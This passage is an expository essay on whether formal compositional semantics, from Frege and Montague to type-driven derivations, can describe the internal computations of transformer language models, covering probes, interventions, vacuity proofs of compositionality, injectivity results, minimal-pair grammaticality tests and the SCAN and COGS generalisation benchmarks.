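# Can compositional semantics and other linguistic frameworks describe what language models compute internally?

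## Background: how linguists compute the meaning of a sentence, and how a transformer processes one

Compositional semantics is the part of linguistics that explains how the meaning of a sentence depends on the meanings of its words and on how grammar combines them. Its most developed form, formal semantics, uses tools from logic and set theory, and linguists and philosophers have been developing it since about 1970. A large language model is a program that predicts how a text continues. Almost all current ones are transformers, a type of neural network introduced in 2017. These models can handle sentences that appear nowhere in their training text, which is the ability that semanticists set out to explain in human speakers. This raises the question of whether the semanticists' account also describes what happens inside a model, or only the text it produces. Answering it requires a fairly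 exact picture of what a semantic theory computes and what a transformer computes.

### Frege and Montague

Speakers understand sentences they have never heard, and there is no longest sentence, so nobody can have learned their meanings one by one. In the textbook *Invitation to Formal Semantics*, Coppock and Champollion (2025) draw the usual conclusion that the meaning of a phrase must depend systematically on the meanings of its parts. Linguists call this principle compositionality.

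Two ideas from the German logician Gottlob Frege made the principle workable. In 1892 he distinguished what an expression stands for from how it presents that thing. "The morning star" and "the evening star" both stand for Venus, yet someone can understand both phrases without knowing that they name the same planet. Semanticists call what an expression stands for its denotation, which may be an individual, a set, a truth value or a function. Frege's other idea was that some meanings are incomplete. "Barks" has a gap, and when "Fido" fills it, the result is something true or false. In mathematics, something that yields a value when its gap is filled is a function, so Frege could treat combining two meanings as applying a function to an argument.

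The American logician Richard Montague (1930–1971) turned this into a theory of English. He saw "no important theoretical difference" between natural languages and the artificial languages of logic, as the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Montague Semantics* (2011) quotes him, so he treated a piece of English as a logician treats a formal language. He listed the words, stated the rules that build phrases out of them, and paired each rule with a second rule that gives the meaning of the new phrase. These meanings are defined relative to a model, which is a collection of individuals together with a statement of which words stand for which of them, and is unrelated to a language model. The theory leaves open whether any actual dog barks, but it specifies whether "Fido barks" is true in each possible model. Semanticists call this the sentence's truth conditions.

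Montague wanted above all to account for truth and entailment. One sentence entails another if the second must be true whenever the first is. For example, suppose "walk" denotes the set of walkers, "sing" denotes the set of singers, and "and" between two verbs forms the overlap of their sets. Then "John walks and sings" places John in the overlap, and therefore among the walkers, so it entails "John walks". This entailment follows from the definitions and doesn't have to be stated separately.

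Montague thought of semantics as mathematics, not as a description of the steps a speaker's brain goes through. Coppock and Champollion describe semantics as something people know when they know a language, which is closer to how many linguists see it now. But knowing a system of rules is not the same as applying them in a fixed order. A semantic theory could therefore be right about which sentences entail which others even if no speaker or machine ever carried out its derivations. Determining whether a language model carries them out requires separate evidence.

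### Types and function application

Types specify what each function takes and returns. The two basic types are *e* (for "entity"), the type of individuals, and *t*, the type of truth values. All other types are built from these two by one rule. If *a* and *b* are types, then ⟨*a*,*b*⟩ is the type of functions that take something of type *a* and return something of type *b*. A name such as "Fido" has type *e*, and a sentence has type *t*. An intransitive verb such as "barks" takes an individual and returns true or false, so its type is ⟨*e*,*t*⟩. Common nouns have the same type. A function of type ⟨*e*,*t*⟩ is equivalent to the set of individuals for which it returns true, so semanticists use "the set of dogs" and "the function that returns true for dogs" interchangeably.

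A transitive verb takes its two arguments one at a time, so "loves" has type ⟨*e*,⟨*e*,*t*⟩⟩. In Coppock and Champollion's example, "Agnetha loves Björn", the verb first takes Björn and returns a function, the property of loving Björn. That function then takes Agnetha and returns a truth value.

The rule used here is Function Application, which operates on the branching points of a syntax tree. The tree is a diagram that shows which words form a constituent, a group of words that grammar treats as one unit. If one of a constituent's two immediate parts denotes a function of type ⟨*a*,*b*⟩ and the other denotes something of type *a*, the constituent denotes the result of applying the function to the argument, and that result has type *b*. The order of the parts in the sentence doesn't matter, because their types determine which is the function. A point in the tree with only one part below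 it has the same meaning as that part. The linguist stipulates the meanings of single words, which are at the bottom of the tree.

### A derivation: "every dog barks"

The example world contains three individuals. Fido and Rex are dogs, Ann is a person, and all three bark. The sentence "every dog barks" has two immediate parts, the noun phrase "every dog" and the verb "barks", and the noun phrase consists of "every" and "dog". These parts form a tree, which the derivation follows from the bottom up.

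| Constituent | Type | Denotation in the toy world |
|---|---|---|
| dog | ⟨*e*,*t*⟩ | the set {Fido, Rex} |
| barks | ⟨*e*,*t*⟩ | the set {Fido, Rex, Ann} |
| every | ⟨⟨*e*,*t*⟩,⟨⟨*e*,*t*⟩,*t*⟩⟩ | takes a set A, then a set B; returns true if A lies inside B |
| every dog | ⟨⟨*e*,*t*⟩,*t*⟩ | takes a set B; returns true if B contains Fido and Rex |
| every dog barks | *t* | true |

The long type of "every" means that the word takes two sets, one after the other, and returns a truth value. Its denotation, written in the lambda calculus (a formal language for writing functions), is λ*P*λ*Q*.∀*x*[*P*(*x*) → *Q*(*x*)]. This function returns true if every member of the set *P* is also a member of the set *Q*.

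The first application gives "every" the set of dogs and returns the denotation of "every dog", a function that takes a second set. The three individuals in this world form eight possible sets, counting the empty one, and the function returns true for exactly two of them, {Fido, Rex} and {Fido, Rex, Ann}. The second application gives this function the set of barkers, which is one of those two sets, so the sentence is true.

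If Rex stops barking, the barkers are Fido and Ann, so the last function application returns false and the sentence is false. The denotation of "every dog" does not change, because this intermediate result depends only on "every" and "dog". It would be the same in "every dog sleeps" or "every dog is brown".

The tree determines which groups of words receive a meaning. In this derivation, "dog barks" receives none because the two words, although adjacent, do not form a constituent. Their types would not fit anyway, since each word denotes a function that takes an individual, so neither can take the other as its argument.

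The phrase "every dog" does not name an individual, and a function on sets is the simplest denotation that gives the right results. Older proposals had such phrases stand for a special individual. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, the philosopher David Lewis rejected this idea by asking what colour the universal pig would be. Coppock and Champollion give a more formal test. Any individual is either brown or not brown, so if "every dog" stood for an individual, "every dog is brown or every dog is not brown" could never be false. But it is false if Fido is a brown dog and Rex is a white one.

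### "Fake gun": an adjective as a function

For many adjectives, though not all, the meaning of an adjective and noun together is the overlap between two sets. A grey dog is something that is grey and is a dog, so "grey dog" denotes everything that is in both the set of grey things and the set of dogs.

Not every adjective combines with a noun by intersection. If "fake gun" denoted the overlap of the fake things and the guns, every fake gun would be a gun, but on the ordinary understanding of the phrase, no fake gun is. Linguists can handle this by treating the adjective as a function on noun meanings. "Fake" takes the meaning of "gun" and returns a different noun meaning, roughly "thing made to pass for a gun". Because the result is also a noun meaning, "every" can combine with "fake gun" just as it does with "gun".

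The function for "fake" needs more than the set of things a noun denotes in one world. The toy world contains no guns and no diamonds, so both nouns denote the empty set there, and a function that received only that set would have to return the same result for "fake gun" and "fake diamond". Montague's theory already included something richer, the intension, which is a function that gives an expression's denotation for each possible world and moment of time. "Gun" and "diamond" have different intensions even though they denote the same set in the toy world, so a function that takes intensions can return different results for them. Montague's favourite example, "John seeks a unicorn", illustrates a similar need, since John can seek a unicorn even if none exist.

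The lesson for studying language models is that semanticists usually describe one meaning in a phrase as acting on another, rather than the two simply overlapping or adding up, and the effect may depend entirely on the word.

### Words as vectors

Formal semantics explains little about what makes something a dog. In *A Primer on Computational Semantics for Artificial Intelligence Systems*, Kennington (2026) objects from a computer scientist's perspective that although one can translate "big gray elephant" into logic, the formula contains no information about when "gray" should return true.

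A separate tradition, distributional semantics, starts from individual words and the observation that words with similar meanings tend to appear in similar contexts. In the simplest version, one picks a list of common words and counts how often each appears within, say, five words of the word under study in a large body of text. The counts form a vector, or list of numbers. In the example that Kennington reproduces, "apricot" and "pineapple" both occur near "boil", "large", "sugar" and "water", while "digital" and "information" both occur near "arts", "data", "function" and "summarized". The two fruits therefore get the same vector, and "digital" and "information" share a different one, without anyone having to define the words. But counting gives vectors only for words, and leaves open how to combine them to represent a phrase.

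### What a transformer does with a sentence

Transformers also start from word vectors, but they learn them differently. Decoder-only transformers, such as the GPT models, matter most for this subject. Their basic task is to predict the next piece of a text from everything before it.

A transformer processes text as tokens. A frequent word is usually one token, while the tokenizer splits rarer words into several. *Semantics and Deep Learning* (Abzianidze, Bylinina and Paperno, 2024) gives the example of "nobler" in Hamlet's monologue, which GPT-4's tokenizer splits into "nob" and "ler". Neither piece is a unit of meaning, so the tokens a transformer starts with may not match the units at the bottom of a semanticist's tree.

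Each token in the vocabulary has its own vector of hundreds or thousands of numbers, called its embedding. The model also needs information about the order of the tokens to distinguish "dog bites man" from "man bites dog". In the original design, it adds a second vector that encodes the position. The resulting vectors then pass through a stack of layers, often several dozen, and each layer updates the vector at every position. The vector at one token position after a given layer is called a hidden state.

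Within a layer there are two main operations. Attention moves information between positions. From the vector at each position the model computes three others by multiplying it with matrices of learned numbers: a query, a key and a value. It compares the query at one position with the keys at all the positions available to it, turns the scores into weights that sum to one, and adds up the values in those proportions. For all positions at once the calculation is

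Attention(Q, K, V) = softmax(QKᵀ / √d) V,

where d is the length of a key vector and softmax is the step that makes the weights positive and lets them sum to one. The model adds the result to the vector it had before. A layer runs several such calculations, or attention heads, side by side.

Abzianidze and colleagues work through a small example, "the cat is sitting", using three-number vectors. At "is", the attention weights are 0.86 on "cat" and 0.14 on "is" itself. At "sitting", all the weight is on "is", whose value vector is (2.3, −2.6, −3). Adding this to the old vector for "sitting", (−7, 2, 7), gives (−4.7, −0.6, 4). After this step, "sitting" has received nothing from "cat". But the vector at "is" now contains some information from "cat", so "sitting" can get that information through "is" in the next layer. Information can move through a sentence in stages like this, and its path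 need not follow the branches of a syntax tree, though it may. For example, they suggest that a head could approximate a rule such as copying features of the nearest noun on the left into a verb's vector.

In a decoder-only model, each position can attend only to itself and earlier positions, so the hidden states at a constituent can carry information about the words before it but not the words after it. In "every dog barks", whatever the model has computed about "every dog" by the time it reaches "dog" cannot depend on "barks". In "Agnetha loves Björn", the verb phrase "loves Björn" is complete only at "Björn". By then, information about Agnetha may already have reached every state from which one might read the verb phrase's meaning, whereas in the semanticist's derivation that meaning does not depend on the subject.

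The other operation, the feed-forward step, works on each position separately. It multiplies the vector by a matrix, sets every negative number to zero, multiplies by a second matrix and adds the result to the original vector: v + W₂ max(0, W₁v). Newer models vary the middle step. These matrices contain most of a transformer's learned numbers. Because the middle step is not a weighted sum, the model's response to a combination of features can differ from the sum of its responses to each one. This might matter, for example, when a noun follows "fake".

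After the last layer, the model turns the hidden state at the final position into a score for every token in its vocabulary, and softmax turns the scores into probabilities. For "The cat is sitting", Abzianidze and colleagues show a score of 7.5 and a probability of 0.34 for a full stop, 7.1 and 0.23 for "on", and 6.0 and 0.08 for "under". In training, an algorithm adjusts all the learned numbers a little at a time so that the token that actually came next gets a higher probability. Developers then usually train the model further to follow instructions. The model receives no syntax trees, types or truth values as such, at least during next-token training, so if it has learned anything like them, it did so because they helped with prediction.

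### Probes and interventions

Hidden states are long lists of numbers, and nobody can tell what they encode by looking at them. Researchers have two basic methods for finding out.

A probe is a small classifier that a researcher trains to read a property from hidden states. For example, a researcher might test whether the state at "dog" carries information about the word before it. The researcher runs many noun phrases beginning with "every", "some" or "no" through the language model and saves the hidden state at the noun after a chosen layer. The classifier then learns to identify the first word from the saved vector alone. It is often only a weighted sum of the vector's numbers, with one set of weights for each possible answer, and the language model itself does not change. The researcher then tests the classifier on phrases it was not trained on. The embedding of "dog" is the same after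 "every" as after "no", so if the classifier succeeds at a later layer, attention must have carried information from the first word to the noun. Success shows that the information is present in a form the classifier can find, but not that the model uses it.

An intervention tests whether a model uses the information in a hidden state. The researcher changes the state during a run, lets the remaining layers process it, and checks whether the output changes as a hypothesis predicts. A common method is to run the model on two inputs and transplant a state from one run into the other. For example, the state at "dog" in a run on "no dog" could replace the state at "dog" in a run on "every dog". If the model stores a combined result for the noun phrase at that position and uses it later, its predictions should shift toward what fits "no dog". If it instead uses the state at "every", the transplant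 may have little effect, because that state is unchanged. The strength of the evidence depends on which alternative explanations the researcher has ruled out.

### The question

A semantic derivation of "every dog barks" contains five denotations, two of which come from combining others. If each word is one token, a transformer with forty layers has 120 hidden states for the same sentence, and none of them is labelled as a node in a tree. We should not expect to find the set {Fido, Rex} or a lambda formula among them. The formula is dispensable even within semantics. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy stresses that for Montague the translation into logic was a notational convenience, and that any equivalent formula would do. We would have to recognise a counterpart to the meaning of "every dog" by its place in the computation. It would be a state, or a pattern across several states,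 that the network forms from "every" and "dog" together and then uses when it processes "barks". Formal semantics posits an intermediate result of this kind for each constituent, which is the constituent's meaning. The question is whether the network computes anything that corresponds to those results, and whether it gets from one to the next as the derivation does.

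## What the principle of compositionality does and does not rule out

The derivation of "every dog barks" follows the principle of compositionality because each phrase's denotation comes from the denotations of its immediate parts. Whether a network's hidden states also follow the principle depends on what would violate it, which is less obvious than the principle's wording suggests.

### The formula and the substitution test

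Westerståhl (1998), in *On Mathematical Proofs of the Vacuity of Compositionality*, states the principle with very few assumptions. Let *m* be the function that gives each expression its meaning, and let *F* be a syntactic rule that builds one expression out of *k* parts. Then *m* is compositional if every such rule has a matching function *G* on meanings, so that

m(F(a₁, …, aₖ)) = G(m(a₁), …, m(aₖ))

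whenever the rule can combine the parts a₁ to aₖ. In the derivation, one *F* joined a noun phrase to a verb, and its *G* applied the first denotation to the second. *G* receives the meanings of the parts and nothing else. It has no access to their spelling or to the sentence before. The arrangement of the parts can still matter, so "dog bites man" and "man bites dog" may differ in meaning although they contain the same words.

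An equivalent test is easier to apply. Replacing a part with a synonym must never change the meaning of the whole. If *G* exists, this has to hold, because *G* gets the same input both times. Conversely, if such replacements never change the meaning of the whole, and synonyms always fit the same rules, one can build *G* as a table. For each list of meanings, one picks expressions that have them, combines the expressions, and enters the meaning of the result. The entries never conflict, because the choice of expressions makes no difference. To show that an assignment of meanings is not compositional, one therefore needs two synonyms that give the whole different meanings under the same rule.

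"Fake gun" and "fake diamond" are such a case if the toy world also contains a toy pistol but no imitation diamonds. The nouns have the same denotation in that world but the phrases don't, so denotations in a single world fail the test. Intensions pass in this case because the nouns have different intensions and so don't count as synonyms.

Semanticists often repair such a failure by including more in the meanings. Westerståhl discusses an example from Groenendijk and Stokhof. "A man is walking in the park" is true in exactly the same situations as "It isn't the case that every man isn't walking in the park". But "He whistles" can refer back to the man after the first sentence and not after the second. If meanings are truth conditions, the two sentences are synonymous but not interchangeable, so the test fails. Groenendijk and Stokhof restored compositionality by replacing truth conditions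 with a dynamic kind of meaning, which includes what a sentence makes available to later ones. Sentences of the form "John believes that …" also cause failures, because someone may believe one of two apparently synonymous sentences and not the other. Westerståhl considers the attempted repairs for these sentences less successful.

### A compositional encoding for any semantics

In 1994 Zadrozny, in *From compositional to systematic semantics*, proved that a repair of some kind always exists. He starts from any assignment *m*, however irregular, and constructs a new one, μ, that gives each expression a table. One entry in the table for an expression *s* records the old meaning of *s*. The other entries cover everything that can follow *s*: each pairs the new meaning of an expression *t* with the new meaning of the combination *s*·*t*. As a result,

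μ(s·t) = μ(s)(μ(t)) and μ(s)(s) = m(s).

By the first equation, the new meanings combine by function application. By the second, anyone can look up the old meanings in the new ones. (The tables may contain themselves, so Zadrozny needs a set theory that permits this. Westerståhl shows that almost the same idea works with ordinary sets.)

Zadrozny applies the construction to "high seas", an idiom that means the open sea and doesn't refer to height. The table for "high" maps "wall" to a high wall and "seas" to the open sea. The idiom no longer counts as an exception, because a function defined case by case is still a function.

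Westerståhl achieves the same effect much more simply, by defining the new meaning of each expression as the pair of the expression itself and its old meaning. No two expressions now share a meaning, so there are no synonyms on which to run the substitution test, and a suitable *G* must exist. The same holds if every English phrase is given a different random number. Each number identifies its phrase, so there is a function from the numbers of the parts to the number of the whole, even though the numbers carry no information about meaning.

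### What gives the principle content

Westerståhl objects that Zadrozny's construction avoids the problem. Suppose two words have the same meaning but produce different meanings when combined with a third. Zadrozny's μ removes this counterexample to compositionality by assigning the two words different tables, without any reason to think that they differed in meaning all along.

Also in 1998, the philosophers Kazmi and Pelletier raised two related objections, which Lappin and Zadrozny answer in *Compositionality, Synonymy, and the Systematic Representation of Meaning*. The first is that μ replaces meanings with something else, so it is not a semantics of the original language. The second is that the identity function, which maps each expression to itself, is also compositional and would also let one recover the old meanings, but nobody would call it a theory of meaning. Lappin and Zadrozny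 reply that semanticists since Montague have routinely replaced simple meanings with functions, and that μ, unlike the identity function, supplies meanings. They also prove that a version of μ gives two expressions the same meaning whenever one can replace the other in every context without changing the meaning. They regard the demand that μ also respect a looser, intuitive sense of synonymy as an extra condition that isn't part of the principle.

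That last point supports most of the critics' argument. The formula excludes nothing if we can choose the meanings freely. It can exclude a good deal once independent judgments fix the meanings, but the grammar has to be fixed too. Westerståhl discusses an earlier theorem by Janssen, which shows that any meanings can be made compositional for a very wide class of languages if we can replace the grammar with a new one.

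Lappin and Zadrozny describe theories that they call systematic but not compositional, in which the parts of a sentence determine a set of possible readings. For example, "Every dog chased a cat" has one reading in which every dog chased the same cat and another in which the cats may differ. If the whole set counts as the sentence's meaning, however, such a theory may be compositional after all, so the answer again depends on what one takes meanings to be.

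Zadrozny himself proposes restricting *G*. He compares two grammars for numerals, one that adds a digit *D* at the right end of a numeral *N* and one that adds it at the left. In both, a numeral means its ordinary numerical value. For the first grammar, 10 × *N* + *D* always gives the right value, so a 3 after "12" gives 123. For the second, the value of the new digit depends on how many digits follow it. A 3 is worth 30 in front of "5" and 300 in front of "50". Zadrozny proves that no polynomial in *D* and *N* always gives the right value for the second grammar. No other function of *D* and *N* does either, because his grammar allows leading zeros. "5" and "05" both mean 5, but adding a 3 in front turns the first into 35 and the second into 305, so the second grammar fails the substitution test.

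Even where some function exists, restricting its form can let us predict new values. Suppose the function for the first grammar must have the form *aN* + *bD* + *c*. The values of "00", "01" and "10" then give *c* = 0, *b* = 1 and *a* = 10, and from these we can predict the value of every other numeral. By contrast, a polynomial of unlimited degree can match any finite list of values, including wrong ones, so a match wouldn't help us predict the value of the next numeral.

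### Networks that give every phrase its own vector

One might feed a phrase to a language model on its own and treat the hidden state at the last token as the phrase's meaning. If no two phrases get the same vector, a composition function automatically exists, just as it does for the random numbers.

Nikolaou, Mencattini and colleagues (2025), in *Language Models are Injective and Hence Invertible*, prove that this premise holds with probability one for standard decoder-only transformers. "Injective" means that different inputs always give different outputs. For any two different prompts, they treat the squared distance between the final hidden states as a function of the model's learned parameters. If every component is real-analytic (a strong form of smoothness), this distance is either zero for every parameter setting or zero only on a set of settings with no volume. They rule out the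 first case by constructing one setting that gives the two prompts different final hidden states, for example by making an attention head at the last position attend to the first token where the prompts differ. Random initialization therefore avoids the zero-distance settings with probability one, and they prove that this remains true after any finite number of ordinary training steps.

The theorem would not hold if someone deliberately gave two vocabulary items the same embedding. It also doesn't cover feed-forward steps that set negative numbers to zero, because that operation isn't smooth in the required sense, but Nikolaou and colleagues report that the functions in modern models qualify. The theorem assumes exact numbers, and computers round, so the evidence for actual models comes from searches. A search through 100,000 prompts, or about 5 billion pairs, found no two with the same final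 state. In the last layer of Llama-3.1-8B, the closest pair was 0.62 apart, against a threshold of 0.000001 for calling two states identical. A further search added every possible next token to each of the ten prompts with the closest states and found no identical states among more than 343 billion pairs per model.

Individual components can still lose information about their inputs. *Language Model Memory and Memory Models for Language* (2026) points out that attention, normalisation and the linear maps can each send different inputs to the same output, and that language models are invertible only for restricted inputs. This is compatible with the result of Nikolaou and colleagues, because they consider sequences of tokens rather than arbitrary vectors.

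So the premise is sound, and bare compositionality follows from it. One possible composition function recovers the words from the vectors of the parts, puts them together, and runs the model on the result. This function is the model with a decoder attached. The theorem holds even for an untrained network with random weights, which satisfies the formula without having learned anything about English.

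The substitution test is no help in its exact form, since "sofa" and "couch" have different vectors and never count as synonyms. A researcher can ask instead whether parts with similar vectors produce phrases with similar vectors, but then has to choose a measure of similarity and say how close is close enough. A stronger approach resembles the one for numerals. The researcher chooses a restricted kind of function in advance, such as adding the vectors or multiplying them by a fixed matrix, fits it on some phrases, and tests it on others. Success on the unseen phrases would be a real finding, because the function could have failed. (Interventions face a parallel difficulty if the researcher may match parts of a network to parts of an algorithm in any way whatsoever.)

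### Which vector is the meaning of a word?

In running text, a word has no single vector that a researcher could put into such a function. The theorem implies that, at each layer, the state at "dog" differs between any two prompts that end in "dog" but begin differently.

Representing a word by its state in the sentence under study is circular. In "every dog barks", the state at "barks" already identifies the whole prompt, so a composition function could recover the prompt from that state and ignore the vector for "every dog". Using the word's embedding avoids this, because the embedding is the same in every sentence. But "bill" then has the same vector whether it means a restaurant's bill or a bird's bill, and a word that the tokenizer splits has no single embedding.

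Philosophers of language face a version of this problem, since they attribute to Frege both compositionality and a context principle, according to which words have meaning only as parts of sentences. The two principles are not strictly inconsistent, though The Gradient's *How to Stop Worrying About Compositionality* presents them as at odds because one goes from the meanings of "dogs" and "sleep" to the meaning of "Dogs sleep", and the other goes the opposite way. If a word's meaning is whatever it contributes to all the sentences in which it can occur, we need sentences to find out what it means, but that meaning can stay the same from one sentence to the next.

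For words that clearly depend on context, semanticists let context fix what the word stands for, then derive the sentence's meaning from its parts as usual. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Compositionality in Language* gives the example of "she", which can depend on whom the speaker has in mind. Montague represented context as a list of items such as the speaker, the time and the place, and treated meanings as functions from these lists to denotations. The function for "I" is the same on every occasion, although it returns a different person for each speaker. Meaning is still compositional because context enters through a specified list. A transformer has no such list, and any earlier token can affect any later state.

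Contextualists in philosophy claim something similar about human language, that the interpretation of any sentence can vary with context. Nefdt (2023), in *Are machines radically contextualist?*, argues that radical contextualism is the best interpretation of what gives expressions their meaning in current neural networks. If this means that a word has no meaning apart from its uses, a composition function has no stable word meanings to take as input.

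*Transformers, Contextualism, and Polysemy* (Grindrod, 2026) probably offers the best reply. Grindrod assumes that models interpret sentences by assigning each word a vector that depends on context. But attention computes this vector from an earlier one, and he argues that the architecture allows for a standing meaning, which a word has before context affects it. In this respect the architecture is closer to semantic minimalism, the view that context plays only a small part in what sentences literally mean. A transformer would then not fit either contextualism or minimalism exactly.

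The reply seems correct about the architecture, since the model does have a constant embedding that a composition function can start from. But the embedding doesn't show that the function is simple, or that the model forms a separate result for each constituent, because the whole forty-layer computation is also a function of the embeddings and their order. A researcher who claims that phrase vectors are compositional therefore has to specify the layer, position and surrounding text they come from, and the claim holds only for that choice.

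### Meaning, generalisation and processing

Hupkes, Dankers and colleagues point out in *Compositionality decomposed* (2019) that the principle is about languages and leaves open what it would mean for a model to be compositional. Researchers have used the word "compositional" in at least three senses. Compositional meaning, which the formula defines, is a property of an assignment of meanings to expressions. Compositional generalisation is the ability to handle new combinations of familiar parts. Compositional processing means reaching an answer in steps, with intermediate results for the parts.

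Compositional meaning, compositional processing and generalisation do not always occur together. The phrase "twice the sum of three and four" has a compositional meaning if that meaning is 2 × (3 + 4), regardless of who or what works it out. A program that has memorised a long list of such phrases can return 14 without computing 7, but it will fail on a phrase missing from the list. A network might handle new phrases correctly without producing any detectable intermediate result. A program that computes every step processes phrases compositionally, but it may still fail on long inputs because it runs out of memory.

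Experiments on generalisation measure outputs. Hupkes and colleagues describe SCAN, a set of artificial navigation commands that Lake and Baroni published in 2018. The neural networks they tested were almost perfect on a random selection of held-out commands. They did very badly when the test required longer action sequences than those in training, or new combinations with a word they had learned only in isolation. These were small networks trained from scratch, so the scores tell us little about current language models, but they show how much the result depends on which combinations the researchers hold back. Hupkes and colleagues themselves propose five tests, covering recombination, longer inputs, whether composition is local or global, synonym substitution, and whether a model favours rules or exceptions during training. (Fodor and Pylyshyn's older argument, that neural networks cannot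 explain such abilities unless they implement symbolic structures, links generalisation to processing.)

Outputs can also provide indirect evidence about processing. Hupkes and colleagues cite a 2019 study by Saxton and colleagues in which networks answered mathematical questions less accurately when the questions required intermediate values. Saxton and colleagues concluded that the networks relied on shallow tricks. They may be right, but a network that computed an intermediate value incorrectly would also lose accuracy, and the answers alone can't always distinguish the two explanations.

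## What a model's outputs can show about its grammar

Linguists have rarely had access to the mechanism behind the language they study, so they ask speakers which sentences sound right and which sentences follow from others, and infer a grammar from the answers. Researchers can study a language model in much the same way. They can test it on many sentences without fatigue affecting the results, and they can measure the exact probabilities it assigns, which they can't do with a speaker.

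### Nardo's proposal

Cleo Nardo's *Want to predict/explain/control the output of GPT-4?*, a post on the forum LessWrong from March 2023, makes a general case for studying models from the outside. Nardo rewrites a scene from Shakespeare's *Julius Caesar* so that Caesar stays at home on the day of his assassination, and asks how GPT-4 would continue it. Caesar might live, or he might die some other way. Nardo claims that knowledge of Shakespeare, Early Modern English and late Roman politics would help us predict the continuation, and that knowledge of transformers would not. The argument has five steps:

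1. A network's output depends on its architecture and training algorithm, and on its training text.
2. As laboratories build larger models, prediction error falls, and the models' probabilities approach those of whatever process produced the text.
3. In the limit, someone who knows the regularities in the text can predict the outputs without knowing how the network works.
4. GPT-4's training text covers almost everything people have written about, so experts on a subject already know many of the regularities that matter for prompts on that subject.
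5. To predict, explain or control the output for a particular prompt, it is therefore usually better to study the prompt's subject than to study transformers.

Nardo accepts that the architecture matters more for behaviour across all prompts, because it limits which regularities a model can learn. Nardo also expects the advice to hold only from roughly GPT-3.5 to GPT-5.5, and OpenAI's newest models are already past that range.

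Linguists are the relevant experts when a prompt depends on grammar or word meaning, though Nardo doesn't single them out. In the post, Nardo asks why ChatGPT's response changes when one synonym replaces another. A commenter replies that the two words, "thin" and "skinny", aren't really synonyms, since "skinny" suggests that someone is unattractively or unhealthily thin. This is ordinary lexical semantics, and it partly explains the output without mentioning attention or hidden states.

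One commenter, who does research on the internals of networks, objected to the claim that outputs follow the training text. The commenter pointed out that OpenAI had trained GPT-4 further on example answers and human feedback, so its outputs no longer simply continue the original text. The commenter also observed that a low average error allows large deviations on rare inputs. For example, a model could put 99% of its probability on the odd token "Xf" whenever it estimates that a text has less than a 1 in 100,000 chance of coming from its training data. If those estimates are accurate, this would raise the average loss by less than 0.00005. This matters for grammar because linguists often test their theories on sentences that nobody would otherwise write.

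Others listed behaviour that no expert on the subject would predict, such as getting stuck in a loop or struggling with puns and rhymes. They traced the trouble with rhymes to how the tokenizer splits words, which a scholar of poetry would have no reason to know about.

In the discussion, someone suggests that ChatGPT answers "Paris" when asked for the capital of France because Paris is the capital of France. A critic objects that this explanation works only if we assume the model makes no mistakes. We can't learn from it which capitals the model gets wrong, how it represents cities and countries, or whether it can use the same fact to answer a different question. The critic compares the case to Clever Hans, a horse that seemed to do arithmetic but was picking up cues from the people around it.

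This last objection seems to me decisive for the question of internal computation, though it doesn't refute most of Nardo's argument. A linguist who predicts that a model will continue "The moon" with "emerges" rather than "emerge" relies on a rule of English agreement. The prediction may be reliable, but the linguist would make the same one however the network produces the word.

### Comparing two sentences

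The most direct way to test a model's grammar is to ask it whether a sentence is grammatical. In *What Can String Probability Tell Us About Grammaticality?*, Hu, Wilcox and colleagues (2025) argue that this method underestimates what models have learned. A model that had never seen the word "grammatical" could understand sentence structure just as well and still be unable to answer.

Researchers can instead use the probability that the model assigns to the sentence, which is the product of the probabilities of its tokens, each given the tokens before it. But an improbable sentence can still be grammatical, as in Noam Chomsky's 1957 example, "Colorless green ideas sleep furiously". Researchers therefore usually compare the probabilities of a minimal pair, two nearly identical sentences of which only one is grammatical, such as "The moon emerges" and "The moon emerge".

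Hu and colleagues give a formal reason why this works. They assume that a writer starts with a message *m* and either expresses it according to the grammar (*g* = 1) or makes an error (*g* = 0). The probability of a string *s* is then a sum over all the ways in which it could have come about:

P(s) = Σ P(s | m, g) P(g | m) P(m).

The last factor, P(m), is the probability that anyone wants to convey the message, and it can affect a string's probability more than grammar does. "The moons emerge" is grammatical, but GPT-2, an OpenAI model from 2019, gives it a lower probability than "The moon emerge", presumably because people seldom write about several moons. A model might also give "He went to the store herself" a higher probability than "Cordelia went to the store herself" only because "he" is so much more common than "Cordelia". In a true minimal pair, both strings express the same message,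 so P(m) roughly cancels out and the remaining difference in probability reflects the grammatical error.

They tested this account on about 280,000 sentence pairs in English and Chinese. Across pairs, the probabilities of the grammatical and ungrammatical sentences were correlated, but less strongly when the two sentences differed more in meaning. The difference in log probability within a pair also correlated with the difference in people's acceptability ratings. On the standard comparison, the models assigned a higher probability to the grammatical sentence about 80% of the time.

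Critics such as Leivada and colleagues object that people can judge whether a sentence is grammatical without comparing it to another. They argue that if probability reflected grammar, some threshold should separate grammatical sentences from ungrammatical ones. But no threshold on raw probability could do this. The probabilities of all strings add up to at most 1, so only finitely many strings can be more probable than a given ungrammatical string. Since there are infinitely many grammatical sentences, all but finitely many must be less probable than that string.

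Correcting for sentence length only partly solves the problem. In Hu and colleagues' tests of GPT-2 and Llama-3-70B, even the best measure would rank a random grammatical sentence above a random ungrammatical one at most 75% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing. The critics are right that these simple measures can't replace a speaker's judgment of a single sentence. But the model may still distinguish grammatical from ungrammatical sentences, because the sentences being compared also convey different messages, which affects their scores.

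Success on a minimal pair doesn't show which rule the model follows, either, because a table of two-word frequencies would also favour "moon emerges" over "moon emerge". "The moon behind the clouds emerges" is a better test, because the word just before the verb is plural and the table would probably favour the wrong form. Researchers can design a pair to rule out a simple alternative like this one, but only if they have thought of it.

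### New combinations of familiar words

Another method is to test compositional generalisation. In one test from SCAN, a 2018 dataset of navigation commands, networks learn "jump" only as a command on its own and then have to carry out commands such as "jump opposite right" (turn right twice, then jump). Kim and Linzen's COGS (2020) requires networks to translate English sentences into logical formulas. "Hedgehog", for example, is always a subject in training ("A hedgehog ate the cake") and becomes an object in the test ("The baby liked the hedgehog"). Early transformers scored 96–99% on familiar kinds of COGS sentences and 16–35% on the new combinations, according to *Representational Homomorphism Predicts and Improves Compositional Generalization In Transformer Language Model* (2026). Other researchers later achieved nearly perfect scores on both datasets, but *Can Constructions "SCAN"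 Compositionality?* (2025) points out that they used extra training data or made major changes to the network that nobody has shown to work beyond such tests.

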